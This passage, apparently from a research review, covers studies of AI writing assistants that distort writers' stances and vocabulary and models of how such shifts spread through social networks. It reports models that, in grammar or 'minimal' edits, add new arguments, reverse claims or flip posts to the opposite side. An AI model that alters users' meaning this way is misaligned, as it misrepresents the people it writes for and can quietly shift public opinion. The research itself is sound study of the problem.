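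This warning described which way the text was likely to err, so it was more specific than a general notice that AI can make mistakes. Röttger and colleagues conclude that writers probably don't accept such text out of ignorance. However, a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not see where it has done so in a particular paragraph. The test could also have missed a modest benefit from the warning, because with 154 to 185 writers in each group and three choices per writer, the margin of error for a difference in preference is at least 6 percentage points.

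The researchers tested the other two remedies on 769 writers and 2,543 readers, always giving the model bullet points. One remedy added 113 words to the prompt, explaining the problem and telling the model not to distort the writer's stance. Perceived extremity rose by 6.2 points with this instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The last remedy, called reranking, worked better. The model wrote several candidate paragraphs, and two reward models trained on the earlier readers' ratings helped to choose among them. One predicted where readers would place each candidate on a scale from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (for it). The other used the bullet points to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The system then compared their distances from the midpoint:

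D = |predicted stance of the candidate − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph − 50|

A positive D means that the candidate would make the writer seem too extreme, and a negative D means too moderate. The system multiplied positive values by 0.688 and negative ones by 0.448, because more writers had objected to seeming too extreme, and picked the candidate whose weighted value was closest to zero. For example, if readers would place a writer's own paragraph at 70 and two candidates at 78 and 60, the values of D are 8 and −10, or 5.5 and −4.5 after weighting. The system picks the second candidate, although it is further from the writer's position, because it errs on the moderate side.

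Reranking cut the increase in perceived extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. Since the system favours errors towards moderation, some writers may have sounded milder than they were, and the average would not show this.

With the remedy, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without it. Reranking also removed about a quarter of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, which writers wanted. Readers' impressions of these qualities are correlated, so a filter that selects against one also weakens the others. Röttger and colleagues therefore expect developers to have little incentive to make assistants more faithful.

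### Trust and persuasion

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether these impressions affect what readers do, using another 8,798 readers. They paired each AI paragraph written from a writer's bullet points with that writer's own paragraph on the same proposition. They then selected the 200 pairs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

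In one experiment, 802 readers each received 20 pence and decided how much to give to a paragraph's author. They knew the author would receive triple that amount and could return some of it, so a larger gift showed more trust. Readers gave an average of 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. In the other experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own did.

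Both advantages came mostly from the paragraphs that the AI had changed most. In those pairs, AI help raised trust by 2.49 pence and persuasion by 2.87 points. In the least changed pairs, it raised trust by 0.58 pence and had no clear effect on persuasion.

Röttger and colleagues infer that distortion itself produces the advantage, but they did not assign distortion randomly. A badly written paragraph gives the AI more to improve, so many of the most changed pairs probably began with weak writing. Readers would trust a fluent, informative replacement more even if it represented the writer's opinion perfectly. To separate the effect of distortion from that of better writing, researchers would need pairs in which the AI improved clarity equally but changed the apparent stance by different amounts.

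### Essays that take no side

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found what looks like the opposite effect on stance. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" and gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or took neither side.

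The paper's best-known figure, an increase of nearly 70% in neutral essays, comes from this experiment. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who used an assistant to generate much of their text than among those who had no assistant. This is a relative increase, so it would raise a share of 30%, for example, to about 51%. It does not mean that 70% of essays became neutral or that 70% of writers changed their position.

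The comparison is also weaker than random assignment would normally make it, because participants with an assistant decided for themselves how much to use it. Of the 55, 28 used it little or not at all, and their essays resembled those of participants without one. People with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, in which case some of the heavy users would have written neutral essays anyway. The questionnaire before the task covered AI and writing habits but not the topic, so there is no record of what participants thought before they wrote.

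Some of the neutrality came from the users' requests. In one printed conversation, the user asks for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that it can't bring true happiness. In another, the user asks for an objective opening, then a subjective view, then a passage that does justice to both, which naturally leads to an essay that takes no side.

Compared with people who wrote without an assistant, heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. Like the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study, they accepted text that differed from what they would have written.

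Abdulhai and colleagues also studied professional writing, comparing about 18,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that detection software classed as human and one that it classed as AI-generated. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, although the paper's abstract gives the gap as a full point. The AI reviews also commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility. Reviewers who have an assistant write the whole review may have different standards from those who don't, so the model may not account for all of these differences.

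### Requests for a light edit

People who have already written a text may want only small corrections. To test such requests, Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the first drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised the same drafts after an expert commented on them, so the researchers could compare the models' changes with the students' own.

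The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction, even when the researchers asked for what they call minimal or grammar edits.

The instruction for a "minimal" edit was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which does not limit the model to small changes. The grammar instruction was about grammar, but in the main analysis the model also received the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims and evidence. Grammar edits moved the essays only 0.010 to 0.013 units on one embedding scale without the comments, and about three times as far with them. A plain request to fix the grammar therefore seems to alter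 the overall meaning much less than the abstract implies.

The changes in vocabulary were larger. Abdulhai and colleagues compared word frequencies before and after revision using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and 1 when they have no words in common. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which made the smallest changes of the three models, averaged 0.476 for general revisions, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. This measure can't distinguish a synonym from a new argument, because both change word frequencies.

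In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and used 57 to 90% more adjectives, while the students changed the frequency of most kinds of words by less than 5%. The models also used 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones. These increases are smaller than the rough doubling mentioned in the paper's introduction.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. When the models were asked to improve a story, their versions had on average 31% fewer contractions, 9% fewer first-person pronouns and 14% more emotional words than the originals. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect across 13 measures of style by 32% but mostly left its direction unchanged. Röttger and colleagues' instruction about stance produced a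 smaller reduction, perhaps because a model can check for contractions more easily than it can judge how extreme a paragraph will seem.

Van Nuenen concludes that the rewrites largely preserved meaning, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where unrelated texts scored 0.22. Abdulhai and colleagues used much the same embedding model but concluded that meaning had changed. The conclusions differ partly because the baselines differ. A rewrite can be much closer to the original than an unrelated text is, but further from it than the writer's own revision would be.

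### One essay before and after

Neither similarity scores nor word counts show which changes matter to the writer. One of the student essays argues against self-driving cars, and Abdulhai and colleagues print it alongside GPT-5 mini's grammar edit:

| Student's draft | Grammar edit | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Not having to pay attention "is cool" | It "sounds appealing" | Lexical |
| "everyone on the road" | "all road users" | Lexical |
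| Trials are "proving" that the cars create danger | Trials "suggest" that they "may" do so | A swap of words that weakens the claim |
| The cars "present danger" | They present "new and significant dangers" | Content: a stronger claim |
| They "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" | They are "likely" to be one "in the near term" | Content: less certain and limited in time |
| "too expensive to use world- or even country-wide" | "costly implementation challenges" | Content: an objection becomes a difficulty |
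| Nothing similar | A call for "cautious, well-regulated testing" to continue | Content: a new recommendation |
| Nothing similar | Hackers could do more harm "than typical human mistakes" | Content: a new argument |

The student might find "sounds appealing" stuffy but would accept that it means much the same as "is cool". The call for further testing changes the student's meaning, because the student wanted the time and energy spent on ordinary cars and driver education. In the student's second draft, the closing paragraph kept its original wording. Some of the model's additions may respond to the expert's comments, if the model had them, but none of the content changes in the table corrects a grammatical error.

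Another grammar edit, by Claude Haiku, shows how a change in meaning can be hard to notice among synonyms. The student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The model replaced "perks" with "benefits" and "cons" with "drawbacks", but it also swapped their positions, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. It then dropped "perhaps" from the conclusion that America is not ready for the cars, which made the conclusion more certain even though the reason given now counted against it.

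### More neutral or more extreme?

GPT-5 mini's edit of the first essay adds a blunt statement near the start that the risks and costs outweigh the benefits, then softens the ending. Readers may think the student more firmly opposed than before if they read the opening, but less firmly opposed if they read the conclusion. A single revision can therefore polarise one part of a text and neutralise another.

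The degree of AI use doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, because heavy use goes with large changes in opposite directions. Röttger and colleagues found the strongest push towards extremity when the model wrote a paragraph from bullet points, while Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays among people who had the model write much of the text.

The difference in tasks is a better explanation. Röttger and colleagues' models always received the writer's position, as a rating, a list of reasons or a finished paragraph, and had to express it. In the essay study, the model had only what each user chose to tell it. One heavy user asked whether money leads to happiness, and the model replied that the relationship was complex. A model given a side to argue may argue it more firmly than the writer would, while a model that isn't given one may cover both sides. The topics differ in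 a similar way. People can agree or disagree that Britain should make a vaccine compulsory, but "up to a point" is a sensible answer to whether money leads to happiness.

The measures also differ. If an essay said with complete assurance that money matters only up to a point, it would count as neutral in one study, but readers in the other might rate its author as very confident. Röttger and colleagues report an average change in perceived extremity, so some of their writers could have moved towards the middle while most moved away from it.

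The evidence on how rewriting changes tone is mixed. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of argument rewriting, reports that Llama 3.1 made texts more neutral overall. But a little under half of the texts became noticeably more negative and over a quarter more positive, while average positivity fell only slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4%. Abdulhai and colleagues and van Nuenen both found more emotional words after rewriting. Tone is also a limited measure, because a writer can argue an extreme position in neutral language.

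An experiment could test whether the task is responsible. Researchers would record people's opinions on a set of policies, then randomly assign half of them to tell the assistant their position and half to give it only the question. The same readers would rate both sets of texts, and the same model would sort them into for, against and neutral. If the task is responsible, the first set should seem more extreme than the writers' recorded opinions and the second more neutral. Both kinds of change can affect left and right equally, so whether assistants also push texts towards one political side is a separate question.

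### When only the words change

These studies changed words and content together, so the effects on readers can't be attributed to word choice alone. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, came closer to separating the two. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news outlet, in two ways and tested both versions on readers.

In the first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder synonyms. In one headline, Donald Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became his "criticism" of it. Each of the 176 Republican participants read ten headlines, some original and some softened. They did not trust the softened headlines more, think them more complete or feel more willing to consider the writer's view.

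In the second experiment, the model could restructure sentences. It rewrote the same headline to say that Trump's "stance" was "viewed as" permitting discrimination, and added in the text below that the change "could" have that result. Conservatives found such headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them, while liberals did not trust them less.

Attributing a claim to unnamed others and making it less certain both change the content, much like the changes in the self-driving car essay. The contrast suggests that when rewriting affects readers, it does so more by altering claims than by swapping synonyms. But the first experiment tested only a slight softening. The researchers told the model to keep its replacements emotive and, in most cases, to make no more than two changes per sentence. Even when other conservatives compared the versions side by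 side, their ratings of anti-conservative bias fell only from 63.1 to 59.4 out of 100. "Criticism" is also an odd word for an executive order, and readers may have noticed.

Feroz and Kunst also had six language models answer as Republicans with the same ages, backgrounds and attitudes as the real participants. All six predicted that the milder synonyms would have an effect. A developer who tested an assistant's wording only on simulated readers could therefore greatly overestimate how much single words matter.

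## How small shifts add up across many users

If an assistant polishes one Ashby resident's post about the library and makes it slightly kinder to the council, opinion in the town will hardly change. But an assistant that edits thousands of posts may lean the same way in all of them, whereas thousands of human editors would lean in different directions and partly cancel each other out. Readers may also adopt the altered view and repeat it in their own posts, which the assistant then edits too. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who audited Grok's explanations of abortion posts, also studied this loop by measuring how models change the posts they edit and calculating how far such changes could spread through a social network.

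### Posts that come back with a different lean

The editing experiment used eight open-weight models and one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In one task, the models improved Twitter posts on six topics, including feminism, atheism and Donald Trump. In the other, they turned single-sentence arguments into posts on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty. Abortion appeared in both tasks, for a total of 13 topics. The models received ordinary requests, such as to make a post more engaging, and a system prompt with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

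On most topics, the models shifted posts in a consistent direction, and models from different companies mostly shifted them the same way. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as a push towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to their subject on five of the six Twitter topics, all except atheism. The five included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the lean was not simply to the left or the right. Some of it may come from cheerful rewriting, since making a post more enthusiastic often makes it sound more supportive of its subject. Politics also plays a part, because Gemma's lean in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the researchers gave it increasingly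 conservative instructions.

The main analysis leaves out posts that changed sides completely, because users would be unlikely to publish them. Tsirtsis and colleagues count these separately, and for some topics there were many:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
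| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

These changes go well beyond word choice. One Twitter user asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president, and a Qwen model's version of the tweet welcomed the idea and praised her experience. Another user's hashtag called climate change a hoax, and a Ministral model replaced it with one calling for climate action. The experiment therefore measured slant, and synonyms may account for little of it.

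A model's stated opinion was a poor predictor of how it would edit, with a correlation of only 0.41 across models and topics. For example, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to make other people's posts less favorable to it.

### What the opinion score measures

All these results depend on a score that runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). To calculate it, the researchers took human-written texts already labelled for or against a topic and averaged the embeddings of each side's texts. A new post scores above 0.5 if its embedding is more similar to the supporters' average than to the opponents'. The final score combines five such classifiers. Together they put about 87% of the human-written Twitter posts on the correct side, but only 82% of those about feminism, so some of the apparent changes of side are probably errors.

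The score measures a classifier's confidence, not how strongly the writer feels or what a reader comes to believe. One sarcastic post tagged #feminist, which says that trying to make the world better for everyone must make its writer ugly, scored 0.70. A Llama model rewrote it as a proud declaration of support for equality, and that version scored 0.97. The writer of the original may have been just as committed a feminist as the rewrite suggests, but sarcasm is harder for software to classify.

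Clearer wording can't explain the whole pattern. If the models had only made each side's posts easier to recognise, scores would have risen for supporters and fallen for opponents, and the average would have changed little. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest repeating the test with human participants. Until someone does, it's unclear whether readers would notice a shift of 0.02 in the score, let alone be persuaded by it.

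### How an opinion travels through the network

The network model extends one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) reports that experiments have validated the original model in small and medium-sized groups, which are far smaller than a platform with millions of users.

Everyone begins with an initial opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people read their neighbours' posts, which the AI has altered, and form a new opinion by averaging what they read with their own initial opinion:

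x_i(t+1) = λ × x_i(0) + (1 − λ) × Σ_j W_ij × f(x_j(t))

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and W_ij is the weight that i gives to neighbour j. Each person's weights add up to one. Stubbornness, λ, is the share of the new opinion that comes from the initial one, so a person with λ = 1 never changes their mind. (Proskurnikov and Tempo use the same letter for the opposite quantity, a person's susceptibility to influence.)

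The function f describes what the AI does to an opinion on its way from writer to reader. For the mathematical analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a straight line:

f(x) = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

The number m, between 0 and 1, is the weight the writer's opinion keeps after editing, and ν is the opinion the AI treats as neutral. The AI leaves posts at ν unchanged and pulls all others towards ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the result to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone and never changes opinion.

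Suppose everyone in Ashby starts at 0.5 on the library plan, with λ = 0.3, m = 0.8 and ν = 0.6. In the first round, the AI moves each post from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, a one-off shift of 0.02. Readers combine this with their initial opinion and move to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.514. In the second round, they write posts at 0.514, the AI raises them to about 0.531, and readers move to about 0.522. The steps get smaller, and opinion settles at about 0.532. The total shift is about 0.032, or about 1.59 times the one-off shift.

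Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general formula for this amplification factor:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn, the AI edits every post, and influence is balanced, meaning that the weight other people give to each person also adds up to one. That last condition rules out celebrities. The factor exceeds 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, and with m = 0.8 it depends heavily on stubbornness:

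| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Long-run result of a one-off shift of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.064 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.017 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.008 |

If people give at least half the weight to their initial opinion, the network shrinks the AI's shift for any m. So whether small shifts grow depends on how stubborn people are about the subject, which the editing experiment could not show.

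Opinion shifts less when only some people use the AI. If 60% of Ashby's residents let it edit their posts, and everyone reads the same mix of edited and unedited posts, opinion in the example moves by 0.022 instead of 0.032.

### Where the figure of 8.9 comes from

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations with curves fitted to Gemma's edits, because real edits don't follow a straight line. They used real connections among about 81,000 Twitter users but made up the users' opinions and stubbornness. In the main runs, 40% of users started on the favourable side and average stubbornness was 0.3. As more users adopted the AI, average opinion on abortion became more favourable, in line with Gemma's lean. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

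Across the different settings, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off shift, far above 1.59. One likely reason is low stubbornness, which also produces large factors in the linear formula. But for that formula to produce a factor of 8.9, people would have to give their initial opinion a weight of about 0.1 or less.

The long-run shift can also be many times the one-off shift because the one-off shift is close to zero. Suppose the AI raises opponents' posts by 0.02 and lowers supporters' posts by the same amount, and 60% of users are opponents. The average one-off shift is 0.004. As people influence each other, their opinions move towards the middle, where the AI might raise nearly every post. A long-run shift of 0.036 would be nine times the one-off shift, but still less than 4% of the scale.

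Tsirtsis and colleagues do not state the one-off shift behind the 8.9, so we can't tell from the ratio which reason applies or how far opinion moved. The 8.9 is also the maximum across many combinations of settings, and 1.59 is a better guide to the model's results for moderately stubborn people.

### People who move instead of changing their minds

In the network model, people never stop listening to a neighbour they dislike. In an experiment reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 711 Americans discussed a divisive topic in small online groups for four rounds of three minutes. After each round, about a third of the participants left their group for another, but only 6.4% changed their stance at any point. Participants changed groups much more often than opinions, which suggests that the model's assumption matters,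 though twelve minutes is too short to show how stubborn people are over months.

Some participants had a GPT-4o assistant that suggested messages. One version argued firmly for the participant's own view, and another also considered the other members' views and looked for common ground. Participants sent 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them. With the version that looked for common ground, groups became more mixed than they did without AI. With the firmer version, overall segregation did not change significantly, but the gap in average opinion between groups grew faster. An assistant's tone can therefore change who hears whom, which is fixed in the network model.

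Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a version in which people become less stubborn when their neighbours disagree with them, and use AI less when they hold strong opinions. They report that opinion moved further in the AI's direction when stubbornness responded less to disagreement and when AI use responded more to opinion strength. The paper doesn't explain either finding, and both are puzzling because in the main simulations the shift grew when people were less stubborn and when more of them used AI.

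The model also includes only one AI. If half of Ashby used an assistant with a neutral point of 0.6 and the other half used one with a neutral point of 0.4, their effects on the average would cancel. Competition would probably help less on the 13 topics in the editing experiment, because the AI models mostly leaned the same way. It might help more on international disputes, since Bladon and Bent found that post-training moved Chinese and Western models in different directions on China.

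The model may understate the effect because it assumes that an edited post influences only its readers. People who write with a slanted assistant seem to shift their own opinions as well.

### The Associated Press ban beyond its own readers

No field study has yet measured an AI's slant spreading from person to person, but there is evidence that the effects of the Associated Press ban on "illegal immigrant" spread this way. Djourelova had found that the ban softened attitudes toward immigration in some counties. Firsin (2026), in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes*, found that attitudes also became less hostile in places with strong Facebook connections to those counties, especially among people who got political information from social media. Firsin's further results suggest that the change of attitudes in those counties was the likely cause.

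This supports the network model's claim that a change in wording can affect people beyond its original readers. It is weaker evidence for amplification, which would require the total change to exceed the ban's direct effect. Counties linked by many Facebook ties may also resemble each other in ways that make their opinions move together. Many papers also stopped mentioning legal status altogether, so the change that spread may have been a response to missing information as well as to a milder label.

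Firsin's finding also complicates Djourelova's estimate, which was already surprisingly large. If attitudes also softened in counties that relied less on the AP, comparing them with counties that relied on it more understates the ban's full effect.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Words can spread even when opinions do not. Researchers have turned to unscripted speech to study this, because in writing it is hard to tell whether a person chose "delve" or pasted it from ChatGPT. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words of conversation from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms barely changed. Of the twenty, "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, but "crucial" and "realm"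 became less common.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), since extended with recordings up to April 2026, comes closer to showing that chatbots were responsible for changes in speech than a before-and-after comparison can. The researchers analysed 824,634 podcast episodes. For each word, they estimated how its use would have changed without ChatGPT, based on a blend of other words that had followed a similar course over the previous six years. By the second year after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. The rise was around 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT existed, the words ChatGPT favours most showed no such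 acceleration.

The word is still rare. In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, its use rose from 2.9 to 4.3 times per million words, which could be due to chance in a sample of that size.

Yakura and colleagues also tested the effect directly, with 496 people who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to use one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

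This experiment provides unusually clean evidence about word choice, because the paired words meant nearly the same thing and people were randomly shown one or the other. It shows that people pick up an assistant's words and reuse them soon afterwards. But "mug" and "cup" carry no political attitude, so the experiment didn't test whether people who pick up a loaded word also adopt the attitude it conveys.

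The podcasts also show a possible backlash, which the network model leaves out. The use of "delve" began to fall in mid-2024 and eventually dropped below the expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI. Newer models also use it less, so people may have encountered it less often. When editing research abstracts, GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds that "delve" would appear by about 380, while GPT-5 slightly reduced them.

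Companies can also respond to a backlash. LinkedIn's tool for improving posts was one of the real products that Tsirtsis and colleagues had in mind. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company removed the tool in July 2026 and replaced it with a proofreader meant to leave the user's voice alone. By late August, over 1 million people had clicked the new button, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*. They were objecting to posts that sounded like AI, which is different from noticing that a post leans to one side.

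People also seem to turn against only some of the words that AI models use often. The models that often used "delve" also often used "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", and podcast speakers were still using those three words more than expected after "delve" had become less popular.

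## Whether a user can notice skewed wording

Podcast speakers who stopped saying "delve" had probably learned that chatbots overuse it. It is harder to recognise that an assistant's wording favours one side. A user could notice a loaded word in one answer, a pattern across many answers, or a change in their own opinion, and these are separate things to detect. Most studies have instead measured whether people thought a whole answer seemed biased.

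### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose researchers mix 100 slanted reports with 100 balanced ones and ask people which are slanted. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, calling a slanted report slanted is a hit, and calling a balanced one slanted is a false alarm. Someone who calls every report slanted gets 100 hits but also 100 false alarms, and has detected nothing. A measure called sensitivity, or d′, takes account of both:

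d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reader who is guessing has a d′ of 0, and one with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.

The measure d′ separates the ability to recognise slant from the readiness to report it. A trusting reader might flag 40% of the slanted reports and 10% of the balanced ones, while a suspicious reader might flag 60% and 22%. The suspicious reader catches more slant, but both have a d′ of about 1.

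Asking people whether an answer seemed balanced measures d′ only if the researchers also report what people said about a neutral answer. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics and a city budget with GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Afterwards, 54% of participants with a slanted model answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes" when asked whether the models "were biased in any way".

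The paper's analysis leaves out false alarms. If 30% of the people with the neutral model also said yes, d′ would be about 0.6, and if 54% did, it would be zero. People could say yes without identifying the direction of the bias. The supposedly neutral model also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on some topics, so anyone who called it biased may have been right.

Calling a report "balanced" is also a judgment about whether it is fair. A reader can notice that a report is hard on the council and still call it balanced because they think the council deserves it.

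### Loaded words in a single text

Wikipedia editors often replace a loaded word and note that they did so for neutrality. *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) turned these edits into a test in which people and software were given the original sentence and had to find the one word the editor had objected to. The software found it in 34% of sentences, almost as often as people did. The people also knew that every sentence contained a biased word, while a user reading an assistant's answer doesn't know whether it contains any.

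Some of the words were conspicuous, such as "McMansions" for large houses. But in a sample of 100 edits, 43 involved words that affect how much the reader believes a claim. "Claimed" casts doubt on what follows, while "revealed" presents it as true. Such words are easy to miss because they carry little emotion. One appears in the harsher Ashby report, where the mayor "claimed" that the cut would save money.

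The low scores may also reflect disagreement about the right answer, since the test counted only one editor's choice as correct. *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection* (2021) describes the same problem in news, where online workers who labelled biased words agreed poorly with one another. If readers can't agree that "slash" is loaded, researchers can't be sure whether marking it is a hit or a false alarm.

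People can get better at noticing biased wording after seeing examples. Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, gave 214 people a short introduction to biased language and then a series of statements resembling social media posts. Six groups each saw the statements with a different visual aid, and a control group saw them with none. Everyone then marked the biased words in new statements without any aid, and the researchers scored the marks with d′. People who had seen biased words highlighted did better than the control group. People who had seen a gauge showing low, medium or high bias also did better, but less consistently.

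That is good evidence that readers can learn to detect bias. But the participants knew they were looking for it and took the test right after the lesson. Someone asking an assistant about library hours has had no lesson and isn't looking for bias.

Seeing the alternative wording also helps people notice a skew. When conservatives in Feroz and Kunst's study saw the original and softened headlines side by side, they rated the softened ones as slightly less biased. In the main experiment, where each Republican saw only one version of a headline, softening lowered the bias rating by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An assistant's user also sees only one version. Checking the facts won't help, because people judge even euphemisms to be truthful.

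### A pattern across many answers

A user who reads many answers has more evidence, but there is a limit to how quickly anyone could identify a skew. Suppose a neutral assistant writes "trim" in 50% of its answers about council cuts and "slash" in the rest, while a skewed one writes "trim" in 70%. The user initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be either.

By Bayes' rule, each "trim" multiplies the odds that the assistant is skewed by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Each "slash" multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the assistant really is skewed, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by this much per answer:

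0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

To be 95% confident, the user needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 36 relevant answers (ln 19 / 0.082). Because this is an average, a user who stopped after exactly 36 would have slightly less than an even chance of being 95% confident by then.

The number depends heavily on the size of the skew:

| How often the skewed assistant writes "trim" | Relevant answers needed for 95% confidence |
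|---|---|
| 53% | about 1,630 |
| 60% | about 146 |
| 70% | about 36 |
| 90% | about 8 |

A user who starts out less suspicious needs to see more answers. Someone who at first thinks there is only a 10% chance of skew would need about 62 at the 70% rate.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply only to a user who keeps an accurate count. Someone who asks about council cuts once a month would take three years to collect 36 answers, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. The user must also know how often a neutral assistant would write "trim", since an assistant that writes it 70% of the time may just be describing a lot of small cuts. And if the assistant describes two parties' councils differently, a user who asks only about Ashby will never see how it describes the other party's.

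### What experienced readers pick up

People can nevertheless become good at recognising a model's vocabulary without counting anything. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to judge whether articles were written by a person or by AI. The five who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the GPT-4o articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, a d′ of roughly 3.2. The other four caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, which is close to guessing, though they were almost as confident as the first five.

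The experienced readers relied most on words such as "vibrant" and "crucial". They also noticed that journalists repeat "says", while AI tends to use verbs such as "notes" and "explains". This comes close to noticing loaded words, because the choice between "said" and "claimed" can favour or undermine a speaker, but nobody asked them whether the articles favoured a side. "Vibrant" stands out because AI uses it so much more than people do, whereas "trim" and "slash" are both ordinary in a story about budgets.

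These readers' skill did not always carry over to another company's model. One of them had no experience with Claude and relied more than the others on typical AI vocabulary. This reader caught 97% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged none of the human ones when the AI articles came from GPT-4o, but caught 80% and wrongly flagged 30% when they came from Claude.

Less experienced readers can improve if someone tells them when they are wrong. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a human had written. Those who learned the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. In the group without feedback, people did worse than chance when they felt most certain. Like that group, an assistant's users get no feedback on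 loaded words, since nobody tells them after each answer what a neutral assistant would have written.

Software may be better than users at detecting skewed wording. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading general-purpose models now rival specialised detectors at recognising AI prose, based on a test of 36,427 documents, and can quote the passages that support their judgements. A user could ask one model to check another's wording. But recognising AI prose is a different task from recognising political skew, and a second model trained on similar text might share the skew.

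### Readers who see a political lean

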